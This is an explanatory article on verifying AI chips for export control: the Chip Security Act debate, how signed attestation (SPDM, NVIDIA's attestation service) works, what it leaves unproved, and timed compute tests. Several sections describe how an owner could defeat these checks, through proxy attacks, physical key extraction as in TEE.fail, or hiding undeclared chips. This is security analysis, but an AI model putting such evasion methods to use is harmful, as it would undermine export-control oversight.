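The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, gave a different account in November 2026. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could carry out the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

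Neither side's word is strong evidence by itself. The association's members would bear the costs of the requirements and might lose sales, so they have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Foster supports the bill and is reporting a spoken remark that the people who made it haven't confirmed. The claim about what NVIDIA's chips can do is therefore a second-hand declaration and has less support than an EDID block.

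NVIDIA's own conduct is better evidence against the argument that tracking is infeasible. The company requires its customers to use a tool for verifying location and lets the government use the results in audits, so it must think the tool works to some extent.

It doesn't fully rebut the "untested" criticism. The neoclouds that use Fleet Intelligence mostly want to keep NVIDIA's goodwill, while the bill is aimed at people who physically possess a chip and want to hide it. The 100,000 GPUs already enrolled are therefore weak evidence of how the tool would perform against them.

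Rehman supports the bill's purpose but criticises it as too lax. It calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner who expected a visit could move chips out of the building or borrow some to fill the racks. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long, given the pace of AI development, and urges Commerce to act well before it. Rehman has no legal training and describes the post as not deeply researched, but the objection about predictable visits doesn't require legal expertise.

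China's government objects to the whole approach. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the government's reaction in July to plans to add this bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Chinese officials have also warned NVIDIA about tracking features and possible back doors in its chips. Foreign buyers in general may hesitate to install a chip that sends reports to its maker or to the US government, and customers who distrust the mechanism have a reason to disable it.

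#### The bill in December 2026

The three bills gained support in the autumn as Congress investigated how NVIDIA's chips had reached China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the chairman, Tim Scott, complained of smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott called "trust" the central issue and asked whether American companies could be relied on without perpetual oversight. The senators also questioned Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company.

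Huang told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he also maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the export rules. Both statements could be true, because a seller can check its customer's papers, ship to an approved address and file accurate reports, and the computers can still be smuggled after delivery. If that is what happened, enforcing the existing paperwork rules more strictly wouldn't be enough, which is the best argument for checking chips after delivery.

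The committee's inquiry is continuing. It authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Huang was due to testify in private to the House Intelligence Committee on 10 December.

On the day of the Senate hearing, Scott backed adding the chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that it takes language from the Chip Security Act.

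The defence bill would also have Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. NVIDIA had asked Congress to write the November rule into law, so the company and its critics agree on this point.

The House could vote within days of the text's release, but the bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Foster has already announced a stricter proposal for the new year. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, so the duty to declare would fall on whoever runs the chip as well as on the company that exported it.

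## How can a chip prove what it is?

NVIDIA's requirement for cloud companies outside the United States relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself. A forger can copy anything stored in a monitor, but an attesting chip signs a new report for each request, using a private key that never leaves the chip.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a cloud company says that a server contains a certain model of GPU, and a verifier wants to check. The verifier is whoever examines the chip's report, either the relying party or a service working for it. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines SPDM, a protocol by which the components of a computer can authenticate one another. DMTF is an association of hardware and software companies. An attestation that uses a protocol like this has seven steps:

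1. The manufacturer gives the chip a private key, either by installing one or by having the chip generate its own. Without a key, the chip could only return stored data, which anyone could copy. If all the chips shared one key, somebody who extracted it from one of them could impersonate the rest.
2. The chip sends a chain of certificates that runs from the manufacturer's root certificate to one containing the chip's own public key. The verifier already has the root certificate and checks each signature in the chain. Without the chain, anyone with a laptop could generate a key pair and say that it belonged to a GPU.
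3. The verifier sends a nonce. Without this fresh random number, the owner could send a report that the chip had signed months earlier.
4. The chip measures its firmware and settings. In attestation, a "measurement" is usually a digest of some code or data and has nothing to do with speed. Without measurements, a genuine chip running altered firmware would pass.
5. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together. Without the signature, software on the server could replace the measurements on their way to the verifier. If the chip signed the two separately, an attacker could combine old measurements with a new nonce.
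6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that the manufacturer has published. A digest looks like a random number, so on its own it doesn't reveal whether the firmware is the official version or an attacker's. The manufacturer has to sign the reference values too, or an attacker could add the digest of the altered firmware to the list.
7. The verifier gives a verdict. If the verdict travels over a network, it also needs a signature, because otherwise somebody could change "fail" to "pass". Without a verdict, every relying party would have to interpret the certificates and digests for itself.

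SPDM doesn't specify what a relying party should do when a device fails. A customer might refuse to send data to the server, while a regulator might send an inspector.

The protocol also lets manufacturers leave out some of the protection. Some devices can report measurements but can't sign them, and devices that can sign them do so only if the verifier asks. DMTF recommends checking the signature before using any measurements. A device may also return measurements it took when it last started, in which case a verifier who needs newer ones has to get the device restarted.

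Some devices link their keys to their firmware. When such a device starts, it derives a key pair partly from a digest of the firmware and uses its permanent private key to sign a certificate for the public key. If someone alters the firmware, the device derives a different key pair and can't produce signatures that match the old certificate.

### Changing one field of a signed report

The forger falsified the monitor's maximum refresh rate by adding 68 to one byte of the EDID block and subtracting 68 from the checksum, a method that does not work on a signed report.

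Suppose the owner of a GPU has installed altered firmware, so the chip's report contains the digest of that firmware. The owner intercepts the report and replaces this digest with that of the official firmware, which isn't secret because verifiers need it. But the verifier also computes a digest of the whole report, which no longer matches the one the chip signed, so the verifier rejects the report.

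The owner can't recompute the signature as the EDID forger recomputed the checksum, because that takes the private key inside the chip. Asking the chip to sign again doesn't help either, since it signs the measurements it has taken and not the ones the owner would prefer. (This assumes that the altered firmware can't interfere with the measuring.)

Another approach is to leave the signature alone and change other parts of the report until its digest returns to the original value. An SPDM report has plenty of room for this, because it includes 32 random bytes from the device and up to about 1,024 bytes of the manufacturer's own data, and the verifier may not know what to expect in either. With the EDID checksum, one of the 256 possible values of the last byte always works, and it can be found by subtraction. SHA-384, one of the methods SPDM allows for computing digests, has 2³⁸⁴ possible digests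 (about 4 × 10¹¹⁵), and no publicly known way to match a chosen one is much better than trial and error.

The owner could also generate a new key pair and sign the altered report with the new private key. The signature would be valid, but the manufacturer hasn't issued a certificate for the new public key. A report from before the change would have the right certificate but would fail because its nonce is wrong. The easiest way to pass is to reinstall the official firmware, which is what the verifier wants.

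### From USB chargers to SPDM

SPDM took part of its design from USB Type-C Authentication, a standard that lets a phone or computer check a charger or other device as soon as it is plugged in, before inappropriate power or data can flow. The USB 3.0 Promoter Group (2016) announced the standard in April 2016. IEC's *Universal serial bus interfaces for data and power* (2018) reprints it, and its examples include a manufacturer worried that poor chargers will damage its products, a phone that charges at a public terminal only if the charger is certified, and a company whose PCs accept only storage devices that its IT department has signed.

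The host can send three requests. GET_DIGESTS retrieves digests of the product's certificate chains, which can save the host from downloading a chain it already has. GET_CERTIFICATE retrieves a chain, and CHALLENGE sends a nonce for the product to sign.

The certificate data can also include a charger's power capabilities or a cable's capabilities, so these declarations are signed, which EDID's never were. The difference makes sense because a user can see a black screen and unplug the monitor, but a bad charger might ruin a phone before anyone notices. The certificate shows that somebody has vouched for the capabilities, but checking it doesn't test the individual charger.

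The standard does little to authenticate monitors. A USB-C cable can carry a DisplayPort signal in an "Alternate Mode". The standard permits authentication of products with such modes but leaves the method to others. A monitor that charges a laptop through the same cable could therefore prove its identity as a charger and still send an unsigned EDID.

DMTF released version 1.0 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* in October 2019. Ponnuru (2020), in *Platform Security*, lists "Derived from USB Authentication" among SPDM's guiding principles. Version 1.1.1 of the specification, from May 2021, attributes the security model of some of its exchanges to the USB standard. SPDM also has requests named GET_DIGESTS, GET_CERTIFICATE and CHALLENGE. Version 1.3.3, from October 2025, still lists the USB standard among the documents needed to apply the specification.

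USB authentication establishes which product is on the other end of the cable. SPDM's main addition is a request named GET_MEASUREMENTS, which can establish which firmware the product is running. SPDM also lets the device authenticate the host, and the two can agree on keys for encrypting their later messages.

An SPDM exchange starts with an unauthenticated capability declaration. The host requests a list of the protocol versions, security features and algorithms that the device supports. An attacker between them could remove the strong algorithms from the list so that they settle on a weak one. The device's later signature also covers these earlier messages, so the signature check fails if the host sent one list and the device received another. EDID has no later step to authenticate the monitor's declaration.

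SPDM can run over I2C, the type of two-wire link that carries EDID in a monitor cable, so that link wouldn't rule out a protocol like this. SPDM can also run over PCI Express, which usually connects a GPU to the rest of a server.

SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists support for post-quantum signature schemes such as ML-DSA. Chips that use these schemes would have some protection if the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December turned out to affect older ones.

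### NVIDIA's attestation service

NVIDIA runs most of the seven steps as an online service. A cloud company installs the Fleet Intelligence agent, a small program, on each server. The agent requests a signed report from the GPU and sends it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). The GPU signs the report with a key whose certificate leads back to NVIDIA's root of trust.

NRAS checks the report against Reference Integrity Manifests, files containing the expected measurements. NVIDIA generates them when it builds each version of the vBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. NRAS then returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, which shows it to the cloud company on a dashboard. The check runs daily or on demand. A daily result can be almost 24 hours old, so a customer about to send private data might ask for a new one.

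NRAS also issues its verdict as a set of signed tokens, with one overall token for the request and a separate token for each device. A request covering a server with eight GPUs would produce nine tokens. The overall token includes a digest of the detailed results, which stops anyone from swapping in a better result for one GPU.

According to NVIDIA, the service runs in a protected part of a cloud processor that can itself produce an attestation. This gives customers some evidence about the software that checks their GPUs. But NVIDIA also makes the chips, certifies their keys and publishes the reference values, so the result depends on NVIDIA at every stage.

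A customer who uses another company's verifier may still depend on NVIDIA's. Intel offers a combined check of a server's processor and GPU, but its service checks only the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. A customer who trusts NVIDIA may not mind, but a government that suspects NVIDIA's chips of containing back doors would get little reassurance from NVIDIA's own check.

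#### What the measurements cover

A developer testing a Hopper GPU, from the generation before Blackwell, found that attestation covered less than expected. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the developer reports that attestation still passed after they altered and loaded NVIDIA's kernel driver, the software the operating system uses to control the GPU.

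According to a reply, the GPU measures its vBIOS, its fuses (settings burned permanently into the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The kernel driver runs on the server's main processor, so the GPU doesn't measure it. The processor's own attestation, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, has to protect the driver.

NVIDIA has one manifest for the vBIOS and another for the "driver". The second name can mislead, because that manifest contains measurements of the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The developer also asked whether an outsider could reproduce these measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply didn't give a way to do so.

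### GPUs that Fleet Intelligence monitors without attesting

Fleet Intelligence can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the two newest of the three generations it supports. It can monitor Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, but not attest them, so for these it depends on what the agent and other software on the server report.

NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code and lists the data it reads, including each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation and memory. Cloud companies can check the code to confirm that the agent collects only what NVIDIA says it does, but publishing it doesn't let NVIDIA confirm that a cloud company is running that code. The server's owner has administrator control and could probably alter the agent, or the library it reads from, to make a cheap card appear as an H100. Suppliers on io.net had the same kind of control over the machines that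 reported their GPUs.

Hopper chips can sign reports, as the developer's test shows. NVIDIA's documentation for its attestation software describes a check that the GPU is from the Hopper or earlier Ampere generation. The limit is therefore in Fleet Intelligence, not the chip, and NVIDIA doesn't explain it in the announcement. If NVIDIA extended Fleet Intelligence's attestation to Hopper, it could strengthen its evidence about GPUs that customers already own.

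Until then, a single total for a cloud company's GPUs can combine strong and weak evidence. Suppose a company enrols 10,000 GPUs, 6,000 Blackwell and 4,000 Hopper. If all the Blackwell GPUs pass, NVIDIA receives signed reports from 6,000 different chips. For the other 4,000, it relies on reports from software on machines that the company controls. NVIDIA could compare their serial numbers with its sales records, but a company that had sold its H100s to a smuggler could still report their serial numbers.

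### What the verdict contains

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the attestation result. In version 3.0 of the format, the overall token has six fields, which are the format version, the issuer, the subject, the nonce, the overall result and the digest of the detailed results. The detailed result for each GPU has 31 fields:

| Subject | Number of fields | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4 | Hardware model (`hwmodel`), unique ID (`ueid`), firmware maker's ID (`oemid`), and whether the chip is from a supported generation |
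| Freshness | 2 | The nonce (`eat_nonce`), and whether the one in the report matches it |
| The GPU's certificates | 3 | Expiry date and status, whether the firmware ID in the certificate matches the report, and any warning about a suspended certificate |
| The GPU's report | 2 | Whether the verifier could read it, and whether its signature is valid |
| Software versions | 2 | Driver version and vBIOS version |
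| Reference manifests | 13 | Whether the verifier obtained the manifests and could read them, and whether their format, versions, certificates and signatures are in order |
| Comparison | 1 | Whether the GPU's measurements match the reference values (`measres`) |
| Security settings | 2 | Whether secure boot is on (`secboot`), and whether debugging is enabled (`dbgstat`) |
| Issuer | 1 | Who issued the token |
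| Connections | 1 | Links from the GPU to NVIDIA's network switches (optional) |

Thirteen of the 31 fields concern the reference manifests, because a false manifest would let false firmware pass. The certificate fields include a current status from an online service, so NVIDIA can revoke a chip's certificate if someone steals the chip's key. Without that check, the stolen key would work until the certificate expired.

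The debugging field matters because engineers' debugging access to a chip can bypass its protections. DMTF says not to trust a device in a debug mode that could expose or change its keys and firmware, and distinguishes this from debugging that couldn't. NVIDIA's field records only whether debugging is enabled.

None of the fields gives the GPU's peak or delivered throughput. The closest is `hwmodel`, which a relying party can use to look up the peak on a data sheet. SPDM doesn't require a throughput figure either, because it lets manufacturers choose most of what their devices measure.

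An attested model name is still better than an unauthenticated one. The benchmark software that read the hardware model from a descriptive file would have accepted any name in the file. The counterfeit GTX 660s displayed a false name because somebody had changed their firmware. On a GPU that supports attestation, the comparison with NVIDIA's reference values should detect such a change. But the relying party has to choose the right figure from the data sheet, where the sparse peak can be twice the dense one.

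Fleet Intelligence collects some data related to delivered performance, such as clock speed and utilisation. The agent reports these figures, and the attestation result doesn't include them, even for a Blackwell GPU. A cloud company could therefore send NVIDIA false figures for a genuine, attested GPU.

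## What does a signed chip report leave unproved?

Suppose a cloud provider owns 3,000 accelerators and tells a regulator that it has 1,000. The regulator asks for proof, and 1,000 chips each sign a report containing a fresh nonce. Every certificate leads back to the manufacturer, and all the firmware matches the reference values. The provider's statement is still false, but the reports don't reveal this because nobody sent a request to the other 2,000 chips.

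Whether the law applies could depend on those 2,000 chips. If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 1,000 of them running at full speed for 100 days would do 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. All 3,000 together would pass the threshold in the same time at 40% utilisation.

### What the 1,000 reports show

| Claim | Evidence from 1,000 valid GPU reports |
|---|---|
| Identity | Strong: each report comes from a different genuine chip |
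| Firmware and settings | Strong: they match the manufacturer's reference values |
| Specification | Indirect: a model name to look up on a data sheet |
| Delivered performance | None |
| Count | A minimum: at least 1,000 chips exist |
| Location | None |
| Ownership | None |
| Use | None |
| Completeness | None |

Signed reports can establish a minimum number of GPUs. Each GPU has its own key and its own ID in NVIDIA's attestation result, so a supplier can't invent GPUs as people did on io.net. But a supplier could show the same 1,000 chips to two customers who had each paid for 1,000. Both customers would receive valid reports, and they would discover the problem only by comparing IDs or trying to use all the chips at once.

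The specification depends on how precise the model name is. Intel's attestation service also handles NVIDIA GPUs, and a sample result published by Intel (2026) gives the model as "GB100". That is the name of a chip design, whereas data sheets list products such as the B100 and B200, which have different peak performance. If both products report the same name, the relying party needs other information, such as the firmware version, to tell them apart.

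The protected mode that attestation was built to support can reduce the evidence of delivered performance. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in this mode because someone could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A separate developer mode keeps the counters on.

Processor and GPU reports omit location for a similar reason. The chip signs only facts about itself and its software. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) warns of "proxy attacks", which combine valid reports from different machines. A provider might, for example, forward the regulator's request to genuine chips in somebody else's data centre and return their answers. The nonce wouldn't prevent this, because those chips would be responding in real time.

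The report also doesn't name the machine's owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) points out that an Intel processor's report includes identifiers for the machine but doesn't identify the company operating it, so a stolen server can produce as good a report as a legally purchased one.

Evidence about how a chip is used is a little better if the server's main processor also signs a report that covers the customer's software, as processors with AMD's SEV-SNP do. This works for a customer who wrote the software and knows which digest to expect. A regulator would also have to find out what the software does and what data it processed. A report from Monday morning also isn't evidence about a different program that the provider started that night.

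### When the owner can open the server

A signature is good evidence only if the private key has stayed inside the chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company announced that they had used physical access to a server to obtain the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. *TEE.fail* reports that they could then pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running work outside its protection. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the equipment cost less than $1,000.

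These keys came from processors, not GPUs. But NVIDIA's protected mode relies on an Intel or AMD processor to establish trust in the GPU, so if the processor's report is false, a customer can't trust the combined result, even though all the signatures would be valid, as with BadRAM.

The provider with 3,000 chips doesn't need TEE.fail to hide 2,000 of them, since it can simply leave them off a list. The attack would be more useful to a provider that had promised to run only approved software, or to keep its own staff away from customers' data, because those promises depend on the processor's report.

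Intel and AMD both say their products are not meant to withstand attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't repair current processors with an update, so the weakness is likely to last as long as the hardware.

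NVIDIA sets a different limit. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and exclude "sophisticated" ones. But the GPU depends on the processor, so the processor's limits affect NVIDIA's customers too.

The processor makers' position is reasonable for many customers, because these products are designed for data centres where the operator controls who gets in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes the armed guards and biometric checks at Google's data centres. It argues that a physical attack there would involve several people, any of whom might leave traces or talk. These conditions give a lot of protection to a customer who trusts Google and fears outsiders.

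A regulator checking the data centre's owner gets much less assurance from a signed report, because the guards work for the owner. The owner can open its own servers, choose which employees are present and take as long as it likes. Writing about secure enclaves, the protected parts of a processor, Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Whether or not that is fair to the manufacturers, a regulator can't exclude physical attacks when the company it suspects controls the building.

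### Who can vouch for the building?

Chuang and colleagues suggest that relying parties accept reports only from processors known to be in secure places. Some blockchain projects have begun to do this. It's a sensible precaution, but somebody has to decide which processors qualify.

The operator could confirm which processors belong to it. Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, describes a public Google registry where anyone can look up a processor's ID to check whether the processor is Google's. *Proof of Cloud* proposes linking the processor's report to evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component. Anyone relying on the report would then have two roots of trust, the processor's manufacturer and the company that runs the infrastructure.

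Bronk and colleagues, who work at Intel, propose a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. The owner, or another company acting on its behalf, can sign it. Intel's tool makes these statements valid for five years by default, and the proposed format has no built-in way to revoke a single statement early. If a company sold a server after one year, the old statement could remain valid for another four. The draft therefore recommends shorter validity periods and resetting the processor when ownership changes, which gives it a new identity that the old statement doesn't match.

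All this helps a customer who trusts Google and wants to confirm that a server is Google's, but it helps a regulator checking Google much less, because Google supplies the extra evidence. A signed ownership statement is still a self-declaration, and a company hiding 2,000 chips wouldn't sign statements for them.

An alliance also called Proof of Cloud uses human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware, which is closer to what a regulator needs. The *Physical integrity* post notes that the witnesses have to verify each processor separately, which would be slow for a large data centre. A provider could also move or alter a server after the witnesses had left. The post expresses hope for open chip designs that resist tampering even by their owners, but predicts that they will take years.

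### The maker as root of trust

Even in a perfectly secure building, the relying party depends on the manufacturer. NVIDIA builds and sells the GPU, certifies its key and publishes the reference values for its firmware. It also runs the service that checks the GPU's report and another that tells verifiers whether a certificate is still valid. If NVIDIA certified a key held on a laptop, a verifier could mistake the laptop for a GPU.

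There are still good reasons to rely on NVIDIA. It is the natural source for the list of genuine keys and the correct digest of each firmware version. A customer who rents a GPU already trusts NVIDIA to have built a chip that does arithmetic correctly, so also trusting NVIDIA's certificate adds little risk. The company sells to nearly every large AI developer, so it would lose far more from a proven forgery than it could gain from most false reports.

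That argument is weaker when the question is whether NVIDIA's own customers have broken export rules, because an honest answer could cost NVIDIA sales, so a government might want someone else to check the reports. An independent verifier would also be useful if NVIDIA's service went offline. Intel warns that its combined check of processor and GPU returns no result when NVIDIA's service is unavailable.

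Intel can now check a GPU's report with a local verifier instead of sending it to NVIDIA, but the verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. It could detect a mistaken or dishonest verdict from NVIDIA, but not a false reference value.

Going further would mean examining the firmware and the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's protected mode, describes a proprietary and highly complex system that is difficult to inspect. The researchers had to piece together how it works before they could test it. NVIDIA could make such work easier by publishing its firmware's source code so that outsiders could rebuild the firmware and get the same digest. They would then know which code the digest stood for, but would still have to check it for flaws.

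#### Why a foreign government might refuse

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that chips should not have back doors or kill switches.

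The denial may well be true, but attestation can't confirm it. If NVIDIA's official firmware contained a back door, the digest reported by the GPU would still match NVIDIA's reference value, and the check would pass. Attestation detects changes to the firmware that NVIDIA released, so it doesn't help someone who distrusts the release itself.

Under its privacy notice, NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity from users of the service, and deletes them when it no longer needs them for running the service, security or troubleshooting. A Chinese data centre that used the service would be telling an American company which GPUs it had and which network they were on.

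The company might also have to obey secret orders. The *Physical integrity* post reports that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. The post suggests that such a letter could force Intel or AMD to hand over processors' signing keys, but it acknowledges that this is speculative and gives no evidence that it has happened. Still, a foreign government deciding whether to rely on American chips has no good way to rule it out, and an American inspector would have much the same problem with a Chinese manufacturer's certificates.

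### Replacing a signature scheme

Even with an honest manufacturer and a secure building, a signed report can't be trusted if the mathematics behind its signature fails. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2 December 2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported US government guidance to move to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on weaknesses in other, unnamed cryptography. They wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics, and that they had brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their statement isn't evidence that any attestation scheme is affected.

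It does show why attestation needs a plan for replacing its signatures. A website operator can install a new key and certificate without touching the hardware, but NVIDIA fuses a GPU's identity key into the chip. In Intel's sample result, the certificates for the firmware reference values expire in late 2027, but those for the GPUs expire on 31 December 9999. Intel's own processor attestation uses ECDSA, a common signature scheme that isn't one of the post-quantum standards. Bronk and colleagues also specify a version of ECDSA for their ownership statements, but replacing it there would take only a new edition of the format and new software.

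If someone broke a scheme used for attestation, they could forge reports from any chip that used it. Revoking one chip's certificate wouldn't be enough, because the others would have the same weakness. The manufacturer would have to move every chip to a new scheme.

One way to prepare is to give each chip a second key, based on different mathematics, and record the public half at the factory. The manufacturer can then certify the second key whenever it is needed. Another way is to have the chip generate a new key later and sign it with the old one, which shows that both belong to the same chip. But this works only while the old scheme is secure. Once that scheme is broken, an attacker could sign a false replacement key, and somebody might have to enrol each chip in person at the data centre.

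The chip also has to check signatures, because an NVIDIA GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. An attacker who could forge NVIDIA's signature might be able to install altered firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe immutability as part of the foundation of a root of trust, because an attacker can't rewrite something that never changes. The manufacturer can't rewrite it either, so any part of the signature check that is fixed in the silicon has to support a replacement signature scheme before the chip leaves the factory.

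## Can computing capacity be measured instead of declared?

A timed calculation can show that somebody has computing capacity, with no need for a signature, a certificate or a secret key inside the chip. io.net's hourly puzzle was a simple test of this kind. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) traces the idea to a 1992 proposal by Dwork and Naor for filtering spam. Senders would have to do a small calculation for each email, which ordinary people would barely notice but which would add up to a great deal of computation for a spammer.

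### The speed that a correct answer proves

Suppose a challenger sends a task that takes at least W operations, and the correct answer comes back T seconds later. Somebody must have done at least W operations in that time, so the respondent has access to a computing speed of at least W ÷ T operations per second.

If the task takes 10¹⁸ operations and the answer arrives after 2 seconds, the respondent has at least 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the peak of NVIDIA's H200 as 989.5 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. The respondent would therefore need at least 506 H200s running at full speed, or about 720 at a more realistic 70% of peak. The type of chip remains unknown, because 223 of the faster B300s running at full speed could have produced the answer in the same time.

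T includes the time that the messages spend on the network. This makes the bound lower than it could be, but never too high.

The challenger builds the task from a nonce, as in attestation. Without the nonce, a laptop running at 1.7 TFLOP/s could do the 10¹⁸ operations in the week before the test and return the answer immediately.

W also has to be the smallest number of operations that would give the answer, which is harder to guarantee. AI chips are designed to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), so matrix multiplication is an obvious task to set. The ordinary method takes about 2n³ operations for two n × n matrices, but Strassen's 1969 method replaces eight multiplications of smaller matrices with seven. A respondent who applied it once could cut the work by roughly an eighth, and completing 10¹⁸ nominal operations in 2 seconds would then prove only about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

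### Checking the answer cheaply

A regulator would need its own data centre to repeat the whole calculation. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) avoid this repetition with a method that Freivalds published in 1977.

Suppose the task is to multiply these two tables:

| First table | Second table | Correct product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
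| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The respondent returns 51 instead of 50. The challenger picks columns at random, and this time picks both. The rows of the second table add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the first table by these two numbers gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. But the rows of the respondent's product add up to 41 and 94, so the product is wrong.

If the challenger had picked only the left column, the check would have missed the error. Each round catches a wrong product at least half the time, so five rounds all miss it at most 1 time in 32, and 20 rounds less than 1 time in a million.

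The saving grows with the size of the tables. Monfared and colleagues used tables with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns. Multiplying two of them takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, so a task of 10¹⁸ operations would contain about 14,200 such products. Checking a product with 20 rounds takes about 550 times fewer operations than computing it.

Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025) point out in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* that rounding can make different GPUs return slightly different digits for the same correct work. The challenger has to accept these small discrepancies, but if it accepts much larger ones, the respondent can calculate with less precise numbers, which many chips process twice as fast. Monfared and colleagues suggest exact whole-number arithmetic instead, although AI training mostly uses decimals.

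#### Lucky answers

The challenger can avoid checking thousands of products by setting a puzzle like io.net's. The respondent multiplies one pair of tables after another until a product's digest falls below a target, then sends only that product for the challenger to check. If one product in 1,024 meets the target on average, the respondent normally has to compute about that many.

The number varies with luck, so W is now only an average. A single fast answer proves very little, because if a puzzle takes a minute on average, nearly one answer in ten will arrive within six seconds.

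Monfared and colleagues recommend at least about 20 puzzles for one version of the test. With 20 one-minute puzzles, a total time limit of just under 28 minutes would let an honest respondent pass 95% of the time. A respondent with half the declared speed would still pass about 7% of the time, so the challenger might want to run more puzzles.

### Holding capacity back

A timed task catches overstatement but not understatement, since a fast machine can always answer slowly. Suppose a provider owns 3,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but declares only 1,000. If the regulator sets a task of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, all 3,000 could finish it in 2 seconds. The provider can instead run it on 1,000 and answer in 6 seconds, as an honest owner of 1,000 would. A larger task doesn't help, since the provider and the honest owner would both take proportionally longer.

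The regulator can still use the test in one situation, when the provider says that its 1,000 declared chips are idle. A task that needs all of them will either interrupt any secret work they are doing or finish late. This limits what the provider can do with the chips it has declared.

### Answers from other machines

The bound also applies to whatever machines the respondent can reach. As in a proxy attack on attestation, a provider with no GPUs could forward the task to a rented cluster. The challenger could correctly conclude that the provider had access to 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for two seconds, but could not tell whether the capacity was in the provider's building or would be available the next day.

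Testing at random times makes passing with rented machines more expensive, because the provider has to keep them on standby. Testing several sites at the same moment stops the provider from using one cluster to answer for all of them. Neither precaution shows which hardware produced the answer.

Some earlier work achieved this under much easier conditions. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) designed a program for NVIDIA's A100 that computes a checksum of its own code from a fresh challenge. The program occupies the whole GPU, so hiding a change to it requires extra steps that take a measurable amount of time.

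SAGE is designed to detect altered software, not to measure capacity, but its assumptions show what a timing test needs. The verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, over a link with a delay of about 500 billionths of a second. It knows the exact model, the number of cores and the clock speed. It also has to test the fastest GPU in the machine, because a cheat could otherwise use a faster one to make up the lost time. A regulator on the other side of an internet connection has none of these advantages. The verifier also relies on Intel's SGX, so SAGE still depends on attestation.

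### Recognising the model

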